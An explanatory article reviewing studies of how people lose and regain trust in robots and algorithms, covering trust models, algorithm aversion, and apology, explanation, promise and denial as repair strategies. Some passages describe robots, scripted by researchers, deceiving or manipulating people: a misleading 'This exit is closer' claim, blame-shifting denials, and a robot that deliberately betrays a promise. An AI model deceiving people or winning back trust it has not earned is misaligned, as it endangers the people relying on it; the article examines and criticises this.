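Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 people. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones' alerts were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang first estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38 participants. They then adjusted these to the person using her ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. The model's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang had altered them to use only the robot's record and not participants' actions. As expected, failures generally had larger weights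 than successes.

An error of 0.072 is less impressive than it sounds, because most people's trust settled early and the model received a new rating every ten trials. Assuming that trust stayed at the last rating might have worked nearly as well, but Guo and Yang did not report that comparison. When the model received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

The average also hides how badly the model predicts some people. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types. Bayesian decision makers changed their trust roughly as the model predicted, oscillators' trust swung up and down, and disbelievers' trust stayed low throughout. The sorting relied partly on the size of the model's error, so the label "oscillator" to some extent reflects the model's failure to predict a person's trust.

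Four of the 39 people almost always reported very low trust. The model can reproduce this by giving a person a large *b* at the start, but that describes her attitude without explaining it. A wheelchair user who is sure that the robot means to hurt her might look like a disbeliever, and twelve more good repairs might not raise her trust.

Guo and Yang acknowledge further limits. The model assumes that the robot's ability never changes and that people learn at once whether it succeeded. It also treats every result as either a success or a failure, so a scratched armrest would reduce trust in the repair robot as much as a failed brake. The participants went through all 100 trials in about an hour, whereas the wheelchair's owner may have one repair a year and learn months later that it was bad.

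### Does it matter when the failure comes?

In the Beta model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust, because the model only adds up weighted successes and failures. For example, two people might both start at 0.50, with a weight of 1 for each success and 3 for each failure, and see nine successes and one failure. If the failure comes first, trust drops to 0.29 and then climbs to 0.69. If it comes last, trust climbs to 0.85 and then drops to 0.69. A questionnaire at the end would show no difference between them, although the first person trusted the robot less throughout the session and might well have switched it off.

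In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) objected to the usual practice of measuring trust after a run. They argued that a final questionnaire is less sensitive to inertia, meaning how slowly trust responds to events, and gives too much weight to the first and last events, which people remember best. Their experiment therefore examined trust in real time, along with how people responded when the robot reported its own confidence.

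It followed an experiment by much the same team, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), in which the robot became unreliable at different points in a run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, as well as how often and when they switched between levels of autonomy. Early drops led to different behaviour from middle or late ones. One reason may be that, as with the two imaginary people, somebody who loses trust early has more of the run left in which to take over.

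Another result of the 2012 experiment is harder to fit into the Beta model, whose only input is the robot's performance. Participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on that performance. Perhaps people who have just taken control from the robot infer from doing so that they didn't trust it. A report on the same project, published on the grants website Grantome, says operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of what was happening around it. People don't lose trust over failures they don't notice, so high trust may just mean that they aren't paying attention.

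The order in which people met faulty and working robots also mattered over longer periods. *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with a robot on four consecutive days. Those who started with a faulty robot reported more rapport when they switched to one that worked properly. Topoglu takes this as evidence that first impressions matter, but it could equally be a contrast effect, in which a working robot seems better because it follows a faulty one.

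### Do people forgive machines less than humans?

Most drivers who choose a slow route dismiss the mistake, but many would lose confidence in a navigation system that made it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people generally lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same error. They ran five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

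In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They read the applications of real former students and had to predict how well each one had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers divided participants into four groups, which differed in what they saw before the main task:

- the model's predictions for 15 students, with the true results;
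- their own predictions for 15 students, with the true results;
- both sets of predictions, with the true results;
- nothing.

Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions about ten more students or for the model's. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five experiments, so people who rejected it gave up money on average. The result was the same in an experiment where the human alternative was another participant, so vanity about one's own judgement can't be the whole cause.

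These choices measure reliance, because participants had money at stake. The evidence about their attitudes is weaker. Participants said they had less confidence in the model after seeing it perform, but Dietvorst and colleagues asked them only after they had chosen, and someone who has just bet against a model may rate it lower to justify the bet.

No group saw a perfect algorithm, so the experiments compare people who saw an imperfect one with people who had to imagine how one would perform. If participants expected too much at first, it was reasonable for them to lose some confidence, but they were wrong to lose so much that they preferred a worse forecaster.

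Later work limits the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report three further studies, again with money at stake, in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. In the first experiment of 2015, participants had to accept all ten of the model's predictions or none, so part of their apparent aversion may have been dislike of that choice.

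Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This rules out a general dislike of algorithms, but it is compatible with the earlier finding, because Dietvorst and colleagues had suggested that people may trust an algorithm until they see it err. The patients in Longoni's studies also fit this account, since on average they preferred a computer when they read that it was more accurate than the human. An accuracy figure implies some errors, but reading it may put people off less than watching the errors happen.

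People do not always lose trust in machines faster than in other people. The programmers in Ryan's study lost trust in the supposed human author of odd-looking fixes but not in GenProg, probably because they had expected tidy code only from the human. People may lose more trust in whichever party falls further below their expectations. In a forecasting task that is often the algorithm, because they expect a machine to calculate without mistakes.

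### When a friendly robot makes mistakes

If expectations matter this much, a robot that acts like a person may lose more trust when it behaves badly. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2026) tested this with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure.

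Fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half met an animated version that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a version that stayed still. Each man had three sessions with the robot, and each session had three parts:

1. Pepper and the participant chatted for four minutes about a subject such as travel or music.
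2. The participant imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. Pepper then argued for one he had not chosen.
3. The participant ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change the ranking.

In the first two sessions, Pepper spoke sensibly. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked people to repeat themselves and gave illogical reasons for its choices. The researchers gave participants a questionnaire after each session and used video to count how often they changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. A forehead sensor tracked blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which rises when that area is more active. The researchers also took three saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding.

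| Measure | When Pepper made mistakes | Animated compared with still |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Trust fell | Fell with both |
| Choices | Influence score fell from 0.25 to 0.10 | Fell with both |
| Brain signals | More activity in areas linked to social reasoning | Only with the animated robot (exploratory) |
| Oxytocin | Rose | Most closely linked to lower trust with the animated robot |

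The fall in trust and influence is the firmest result. The influence scores come from Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, a summary on a trade website. The fall in influence may not come entirely from lost trust. Pepper gave worse arguments in the third session, so even a person who trusted it as much as before would have had less reason to change his mind. The researchers could have separated the two effects by having Pepper make its mistakes and then go back to giving sound advice.

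Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether the animated robot lost more trust than the still one. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the animated version. The paper's abstract also calls the animated robot's errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". But *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, by four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), says that errors damaged trust and influence in both versions, and that animation changed how participants' brains handled the errors. Drexel University likewise reports that trust dropped sharply for both. The clearest behavioural difference is that participants' trust in the robot predicted how far they followed it only when it was animated.

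The researchers think this happens because people treat an animated robot's mistake as rudeness and a still robot's as a glitch. They base this explanation on an exploratory analysis, meaning they searched existing data for patterns instead of testing a prediction made in advance. In the group with the animated robot, two regions at the front of the brain worked together more closely when the robot made mistakes. People who showed this response more strongly had higher oxytocin. Higher oxytocin was associated with trusting the robot less, and lower trust with following it less. The researchers suggest that oxytocin acted as a warning signal. They found none of these patterns with the still robot.

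Each link in this chain is a correlation, so the hormone may have had no part in lowering trust. With only about 25 men in each group, a pattern can also appear by chance in one and not the other. Three saliva samples over two and a half hours are too few to tie a rise in oxytocin to a particular mistake. Tiredness could also have contributed, because the bad session always came last in the main procedure. Topoglu and colleagues checked the pattern with the sessions in varying order and with measurements further apart in time. They describe the support they found as small but in the same direction.

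An undated pilot by members of the same team gives more reason for caution about the brain signals. In *Using fNIRS to assess the effects of robot errors on social cognition*, Topoglu, Joshi and colleagues recorded brain activity in eight people during the same kinds of chat, island and painting tasks. One of the two brain regions, the medial prefrontal cortex, was more active when Pepper made no mistakes. The team had predicted this, reasoning that people engage more with a robot that makes sense. In the later experiment, the same region was more active when the animated Pepper did make mistakes, which the team took as a sign that people were judging it socially.

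To reconcile such results, Topoglu's dissertation proposes that a fault-free robot engages the brain when people work towards a goal, and a faulty one does so when they judge it socially. This cannot explain the pilot's result, because the pilot used the same tasks. The pilot had only eight people, so its result may be a fluke. Even so, a brain signal that could support either explanation is weak evidence for either one.

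Ayaz and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only young men and one design of robot. Pepper's errors were also limited to rude behaviour and poor arguments, and it never dropped anything or hurt anyone. A hidden operator produced the errors on cue, so participants weren't reacting to the mistakes of a robot working alone.

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a robot with no hidden operator. It talked with people to help them solve a mystery while the researcher was out of the room. People trusted a version that noticed frustration and offered encouragement more than one that only answered questions, although they did the puzzles about equally well with both. That advantage shrank as conversation with the robot broke down, and people's feelings about the robot suffered more than their judgements of its reliability. This broadly fits the idea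 that friendliness builds trust and bad conversation can take it away. Heron and Lau present the study as a pilot, with a small sample and groups that were not fully random.

### Differences between tasks and people

The brick-wall experiment by Naderi and colleagues compared a task in which a robot fetched bricks with one in which it counted the bricks left in the store and reported the number. The robot succeeded and then failed at each task. It showed a happy face after a success, and it showed a sad face and apologized after a failure.

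| Task | Trust beforehand | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 65.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 |
| Counting | 65.2 | 74.2 | 54.1 |

Naderi and colleagues conclude that trust fell further in the counting task, but the two falls, 19.5 and 20.1 points, are practically the same in a sample of 30. Participants differed more clearly about future work, with 77 per cent preferring that the robot fetch rather than count. They said that carrying is harder for people than counting, and that a wrong delivery is easy to see and to correct on the next trip. Those who preferred that the robot count thought a wrong number was easier to check than a wrong delivery was to undo.

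After one failure, 90 per cent of participants said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After two, 63 per cent did. The average trust score was only three points lower after the second failure than after the first, so people's willingness to rely on the robot fell much more than their rating of it. Several who gave up on it pointed out that it had now made two mistakes in two simple tasks. They may have used a rule of thumb about how many failures to allow, which would barely show in an average score. According to the paper, the researchers varied the order of the tasks, but the results are reported as though fetching always came first, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two failures was due to the task.

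The researchers also divided participants by age. The 12 people aged 18 to 24 reacted most sharply to success and failure, and the trust they regained after an apology soon faded. Among the ten people over 30, trust rose less after a success but still fell steeply after a failure. The eight aged 25 to 30 were the steadiest, and their trust fell back only to about where it had started. Naderi and colleagues call these patterns descriptive, and with groups this small, two or three unusual people could have produced them. Nearly all the participants were students at one university, so the results for the over-30s are weak evidence of how older people outside a university would react.

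Attitudes towards robots before the experiment may matter more than age. The five most optimistic participants lost only a little trust when the robot failed, and their trust stayed above its starting level. The five most pessimistic started with much less trust, and the first failure erased most of what they had gained when the robot succeeded. Ten people are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast fits the Beta model, in which one failure barely lowers the trust of someone who starts with a lot of good experience.

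## Can a machine win back lost trust?

After a bad repair sends the wheelchair off a kerb, the robot may speak to the owner before she decides whether to use it again. Researchers have borrowed four strategies for repairing trust from how people try to regain each other's trust. The table shows how the robot might use each one.

| Strategy | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I fitted that part badly." | The robot admits fault and expresses regret, so the owner thinks better of it. |
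| Explanation | "My camera was dirty, so I misread the size of the bolt." | The owner learns why the repair failed and can judge whether it will happen again. |
| Promise | "I'll test the brakes next time." | The owner expects better work in future. |
| Denial | "I fitted the part correctly. It must have been faulty." | The blame moves elsewhere, so the failure no longer counts against the robot. |

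These definitions follow Esterwood and Robert's *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction), published in 2022. They note that researchers still debate how the strategies work, so the last column is theoretical.

The strategies also overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology, including an explanation, an offer to put things right and a promise not to repeat the failure. Seven of the 22 studies in Esterwood and Robert's review combined strategies, so it is hard to tell which strategy had the effect.

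### How much do words help on average?

Trust may recover without any apology, because time passes or the robot goes back to working well, so researchers have to compare apologies and other verbal repairs with saying nothing to find out how much they help. *Repairing Trust in Robots?*, a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, made this comparison using 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that trust repair had a small but statistically significant effect, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was too small to matter in practice.

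By the usual convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If an apology had an effect of that size, and one randomly chosen person who had heard it were compared with one who had not, the person who had heard it would trust the robot more about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the apology did nothing. With 3,763 participants, even an effect half that size could be statistically significant, so significance alone does not show that a strategy is useful.

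Esterwood concludes that researchers need a different approach. But an apology costs almost nothing, so even a small gain could be worth having if the robot deserves it. The average may also hide strategies that work well in some conditions and backfire in others. Esterwood and Robert's earlier review found mixed results for all four strategies:

| Strategy | Studies where it restored trust | Studies where it did not | Studies where it lowered trust |
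|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These counts leave out studies whose results depended on another factor, such as timing. Explanations do badly in the counts, but the later meta-analysis ranks them among the best strategies. Both results can be right, because a tally records a small study that missed a modest effect as a failure, while a meta-analysis combines modest effects across studies. One of the five negative studies of explanations had only 18 participants.

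### Why do experiments disagree?

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the robot did wrong. In one study in the review, explanations worked less well the more severe the violation was. Esterwood and Robert suspect that other strategies follow the same pattern. If so, experiments on apologies may get different results because the mistakes differed, not the apologies. A pooled average would combine apologies for a scratched armrest with apologies for a failed brake.

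Whether a denial restores trust depends on how much doubt there is about what happened. Denial worked in the study that described the failure in audio recordings, but not in the one that showed it on video. A wheelchair owner who had watched the robot leave out a bolt would be unlikely to believe it if it blamed a faulty part. In most experiments the robot is obviously at fault, so the results may understate how persuasive a denial can be when the cause is hard to see, as it often is inside a machine.

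Researchers also disagree about whether a machine should accept blame. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* reports an experiment on failures in online medical consultations. Trust repair scores averaged 3.99 when the AI blamed itself and 3.77 when it blamed outside causes (*p* = 0.04), a small difference of just under a fifth of a standard deviation. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) likewise cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame did better than denials, and in which a denial could do worse than no attempt at repair. But *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed outside factors. Perhaps an outside cause reassures people only when they find it believable and don't expect it to recur.

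The same words can have different effects depending on the robot and the listener. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Esterwood reports that people thought human-like robots less benevolent than machine-like ones that made the same promise. He also found that people's positive attitudes towards robots changed how well trust-repair strategies worked.

Results also depend on how trust is measured. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all repaired trust in a game with a robot. Players' behaviour showed more trust in a modern synthetic voice than in the robot's default voice, but in questionnaires they said they trusted the default voice more. If a voice can affect behaviour and ratings in opposite directions, an apology might also change one without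 changing the other.

Culture could be another cause, since customs of apology differ between countries. Many experiments can't test this because nearly all their participants come from one country. In Robinette and colleagues' experiment on timing, for example, all but six participants said they were from the United States.

### Repeated failures and broken promises

A robot that makes one bad repair may make another. In *Three Strikes and You are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert studied whether a robot can regain trust after repeated mistakes. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), 240 participants worked with a robot that followed each mistake with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these strategies had fully restored participants' view of the robot's trustworthiness. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* specifies that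 this applied to their view of both its ability and its integrity.

Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness only once, so they could not compare the first apology with the third. Their experiment therefore can't show that apologies become less effective with repeated use, although *WSM-Aware HRI* summarises research on repeated violations as showing this. Webb and colleagues suggest that the mistakes may instead have come too close together for trust to recover in between.

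Full recovery is also a questionable goal. People have good reason to think a robot less reliable when it has just made three mistakes, and the tallies in the Beta model reflect this. If the wheelchair's owner trusted an unchanged robot as much after three bad repairs as she had at the start, she would probably be overtrusting it.

Promises are a risky way to win back trust because the machine may break them. *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports an online study at Heriot-Watt University in which a robot repeatedly failed by giving verbal information that didn't match its non-verbal signals. People trusted the robot significantly less when it broke a promise than when it gave a general apology. A broken promise may do extra damage because the robot has both failed again and been wrong about itself, which some people may take for dishonesty.

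Even a reliable robot will probably break a sweeping promise at some point. If 95 in every 100 of its wheelchair repairs are safe, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten is about 40 per cent. It would do better to promise something it can control, such as testing the brakes after every repair.

A promise can help restore trust even before it has been kept. Robinette and colleagues cite a money game between people in which players forgave a partner's honest mistake if the partner promised to do better, while an apology without a promise had no effect. Designers who want quick results may therefore be tempted to have a robot make promises, but if the robot fails again, its next promise will probably be harder to believe.

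### When should the robot speak?

Robinette and colleagues tested the timing of attempts to win back trust in the simulated office fire, where one detour on the way to the meeting room put most people off following the robot. In other versions, the robot took the detour and then apologised or promised to be a better guide, either on arrival at the meeting room or after the alarm, when participants had to choose an exit. In another version, it told them during the emergency, "This exit is closer."

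Neither message on arrival significantly increased the number of people who followed the robot. All three messages during the emergency did, raising it to about the number who followed a robot that had made no detour. An empty speech bubble during the emergency had no significant effect, so the messages probably did not work just by attracting attention. The researchers suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may not be a next time, while a promise about "this time" concerns a decision people are about to make. They advise designers to have a robot wait to address its mistake until people next have to decide whether to trust it.

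The evidence for timing is weaker than this advice implies. When the researchers directly compared the early and late versions of each message, the difference was significant for the promise but not for the apology. They also excluded participants who couldn't remember what the robot had said. About 56 people were recruited for each version, but only 25 remained in the early-promise group. The two main comparison groups, which received no message, had 56 and 58. The study therefore compared people who had paid attention to the robot's words with a more mixed group.

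Webb and colleagues looked at what happens when a robot gives its reasons at the moment it disappoints someone. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot left a player alone with a fire that needed both of them, because it was helping somebody else out of the building. The player didn't know this. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the robot told the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. It returned after 30 seconds, and the game continued in the same way for everyone. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game:

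| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial fall in trust, but trust recovered further by the end (*p* = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the refusal at first and assess it more calmly later.

This seems to conflict with the office fire, where an early message achieved little. The results may differ because the firefighting robot came back and did useful work, and its explanation gave players a reason to see that work as the behaviour of a good teammate. The robot in the office had no chance to guide people well between its apology and the alarm.

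However, players may have been reacting partly to the rudeness of "I'm busy", and none of them met a robot that refused without saying anything. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, average trust fell almost as much in the group given the explanation (5.8 points) as in the other group (6.4). Webb and colleagues treat these results as different because only the larger fall was statistically significant, but a gap of 0.6 points is tiny in a study of this size.

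### Are words better than good work?

After watching the robot return and help with more fires, players in the "I'm busy" group regained about half the trust they had lost, although the robot never gave them a reason for its refusal. Some of the recovery may have come from time passing, but the result suggests that good performance can restore much of the trust people expect an apology to restore.

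*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. Participants played hospital workers who had to deliver medicine while counting pills. For each of 60 deliveries, they could send a robot or steer one by remote control. Robots working alone succeeded 75 per cent of the time, and after each failure the robot gave one of four kinds of message.

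The researchers analysed the choices with a hidden Markov model, which treats trust as a state that nobody can observe directly. In their version a person's trust is either high or low, and it can switch after each delivery. The model works backwards from what people chose to estimate how likely each switch was:

| Result of the last delivery | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust stayed high |
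|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Failure, then an apology and promise | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Failure, then a denial | 0.00 | 0.88 |

A successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message after a failure. At that rate, it would still take about five successes on average to turn low trust into high trust. Denials protected existing trust but did not restore it in people who had lost it.

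The long explanations also described a correction. In one, a smudge on the robot's cameras had caused its mistake, and a member of staff had since cleaned the lens. The short explanations gave only a cause, such as mixed-up room numbers, and in the model they never restored trust once it was low. People may have cared more about hearing that somebody had fixed the problem than about the extra detail. But they couldn't check the claim, because each delivery was by a robot with a different name.

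These estimates come from only 16 people, so the ranking of the messages could easily change in a larger study. Because every failure came with a message, the estimates also can't show that any message worked better than silence.

Words had a similarly limited effect in Naderi and colleagues' brick-wall experiment. After the robot apologised, students' ratings of its communication recovered strongly, but their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. Everyone received an apology, so the recovery might have happened without it. Still, an apology would plausibly improve people's opinion of how a robot communicates more than their opinion of its ability to count bricks. The researchers recommend that robots correct their mistakes as well as apologise for them.

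These experiments have not compared apologising for a mistake with correcting it, which is the comparison that matters most to the wheelchair's owner. Researchers would need a robot that makes a mistake and then apologises, visibly corrects it, does both or does neither. They could also test payment for the damage, since compensation may restore trust in a way that words alone do not.

### Does the machine deserve the trust it wins back?

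An apology can persuade the wheelchair's owner to trust the robot again without making the robot any safer. If it is still as likely to leave a brake loose, her renewed trust makes her less safe. This is the main ethical objection to trust repair. A designer who chooses messages by how much trust they restore will favour persuasive ones, whether or not the machine has improved.

The delivery experiment shows how this could harm people. Participants earned 50 points when a robot delivered successfully, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 for making the delivery themselves by remote control. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending it earned an average of 12.5 points. Participants were instructed to get the highest score, so they should have made every delivery themselves. Yet people with high trust sent the robot at least 91 per cent of the time, according to the model's estimates.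 Any message that kept their trust high therefore lowered their score by about 17 points a delivery, but saved them the effort of steering.

In the simulated office fire, the robot said its exit was closer. This was not necessarily true, since both exits were about equally far away, but participants generally accepted it without checking. In a real fire, the same claim could persuade people to follow a robot that was taking them the wrong way.

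Mangalindan and colleagues found that denial was the best of their four messages at keeping trust high, but they advise against using it to deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault. They don't object to a truthful denial, such as when the robot went to the right room and nobody was there to take the medicine.

A defender of trust repair can likewise argue that a true explanation can restore trust that a person was wrong to lose. In the earlier example, one failed repair lowered the wheelchair owner's estimate of the chance that her robot was good from 50 to 14 per cent. But if the supplier had sent a part with a crack that no robot could have detected, a good robot would have failed just as surely as a poor one. The failure would then be no evidence of which kind she has, so once she learns about the crack, she should go back to 50 per cent.

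A false explanation would have the same effect on her if she believed it, so she needs evidence that an unreliable robot could not produce as easily as a reliable one. Naderi and colleagues suggest that a robot could show a photograph of the workspace, give a confidence score with its answer or let people check the result themselves. The photograph and the check are stronger options because an unreliable robot can display a high confidence score as easily as a reliable one.

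An apology can occasionally be evidence too. If the robot apologises for a badly fitted part before the chair's owner notices the problem, it shows that it can detect at least some of its own mistakes. An apology made only after the chair has rolled off the kerb gives her no new information.

The small average effect in the meta-analysis may disappoint designers, since it means apologies barely restore trust, but it is less discouraging for owners. When a robot offers only words and has not improved, people are right to remain wary of it.

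## Does suspected bad intent count differently from incompetence?

When a robot's bad repair sends a woman's wheelchair off a kerb, she may suspect that the robot can't do the work, or that it can and chose not to. Later good repairs are strong evidence against the first suspicion but may be no evidence against the second.

### Why good acts prove ability but not honesty

The psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer explained this asymmetry in 1979, and *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) applied their account to trust between people. They argued that people assume some traits limit behaviour at only one end of the scale. People think that skilled work requires skill, but that a skilled person may still do bad work, depending on effort and circumstances. People who see a batter hit one home run therefore conclude that he can hit home runs, even if he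 strikes out afterwards.

People judge honesty in the opposite way from competence. They assume that an honest person would never steal, while a thief may behave honestly for years because somebody is watching. So they conclude from one theft that a person is a thief, but infer very little from one day of honest work.

| | Good act | Bad act |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Strong evidence of skill | Weak evidence, because skilled people have bad days |
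| Honesty | Weak evidence, because dishonest people often behave well | Strong evidence of dishonesty |

Some moral traits don't follow this pattern. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) gives the example of friendliness. A single good or bad act doesn't prove whether someone is friendly, since anybody may be rude in a bad mood. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* describes a limit to the pattern for honesty-related traits too. People expect someone who is only moderately fair to behave unfairly at times, so one lapse should surprise them less.

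The account also seems to contradict the finding that a machine's failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it, since the pattern in the table implies that successes should count for more when people judge ability. But a success shows more ability when the task is difficult, like hitting a home run. Even a poor robot manages most routine repairs, so one success proves little. People also excuse a skilled worker's bad day because she may have been tired or not trying, and those excuses don't fit a robot well. People may therefore learn more about ability from a robot's failure than from a person's.

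### Should the accused apologise or deny it?

Kim and colleagues used the account to predict how an accused person should respond. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant and showed them a filmed interview in which a recruiter mentioned an accusation that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return. In some versions the accusation was that she hadn't known the tax rules, and in others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

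An apology generally worked better when the accountant was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of deliberate fraud. This held for how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. It did not hold for how competent they thought she was or for their general willingness to take a risk on her. The pattern probably arose because an accountant who admits ignorance can learn the rules, while one who admits fraud has confirmed a dishonesty that later good conduct can't disprove.

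Nobody in that experiment knew whether the accusation was true. In a second experiment, evidence of guilt or innocence emerged later, and applicants who turned out to be guilty did better if they had apologised than if they had denied the accusation. Denying fraud is therefore a good strategy only for people whom nobody can prove guilty.

A pilot study with 71 other students showed that the unproven accusation alone lowered trust. An accusation of ignorance also made the applicant seem less honest, and an accusation of fraud made her seem less competent. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because they stopped the film before she could answer. Still, if people judge machines as they judge other people, a rumour about a repair robot could reduce trust in it before it had done anything wrong.

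### A mistake or a choice

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people distinguish a machine's mistakes from its choices. Forty-four students, mostly Dutch, played a military scout in a computer game and followed a partner that could detect explosives. Half had a human soldier as their partner, and the other half had a four-legged robot secretly controlled by a member of the research team.

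Each student completed two missions. In both, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone, and the partner later explained why. In one mission it said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points:

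| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before they heard any explanation, students lowered their ratings of ability about twice as much as their ratings of integrity and benevolence, so they seem to have presumed incompetence. After the error explanation, all three ratings rose, although ability recovered only partly. After the choice explanation, only ability recovered, while integrity stayed about the same and benevolence fell further.

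The partner in this experiment put the mission ahead of the student's safety without meaning anyone harm, and the students' instructions were to search both thoroughly and quickly. Even this mild choice against a person's interests did more lasting damage to trust than a failure to detect a bomb. That is odd in safety terms, because the weak sensor was still in place and could miss the next explosive too. Some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

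The wording may account for some of the difference. The error explanation included "I failed to advise you correctly", which Kox and colleagues think may have worked as an apology. The choice explanation contained no admission of fault, so students may have reacted to the lack of regret as well as to the choice. A partner that said it had chosen wrongly might have been trusted more.

The students responded similarly to the human and the robot. *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (2021) also found no difference between human and robot partners. But Kox's experiment had only 22 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and both partners were characters on a screen. Other work cited by Kox and colleagues found a clear difference. In a runaway-trolley dilemma, people blamed a human for diverting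 the trolley to kill fewer people, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. Hidalgo and others concluded from a series of such experiments that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by results.

The students in Kox's experiment had orders to stay close to their partner, so the experiment also can't show whether they would have stopped following one that put them at risk on purpose. They liked that partner less, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

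### How people treat a robot that cheats

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) observed how 82 people behaved as each played ten rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to freeze the player's spaceship, but in the third round it froze the ship for 15 seconds. It exclaimed to some players that it had hit the wrong button, and to others, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied freezing the ship.

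In the next round, players could freeze the robot in return or choose a weapon that usually earned them more points (about 90 against 58). These are the shares who froze the robot, with 20 or 21 people in each group:

| The robot's first reaction | It then apologised | It then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| It had hit the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| It was pleased | 30% | 60% |

Overall, 45 per cent of players retaliated after the deliberate attack and 21 per cent after the supposed mistake. Many of those who froze the robot said they wanted to get back at it. But the difference didn't last. Going by the paper's averages, players froze the gloating robot about 19 per cent of the time over their next two chances, and the clumsy one about 21 per cent.

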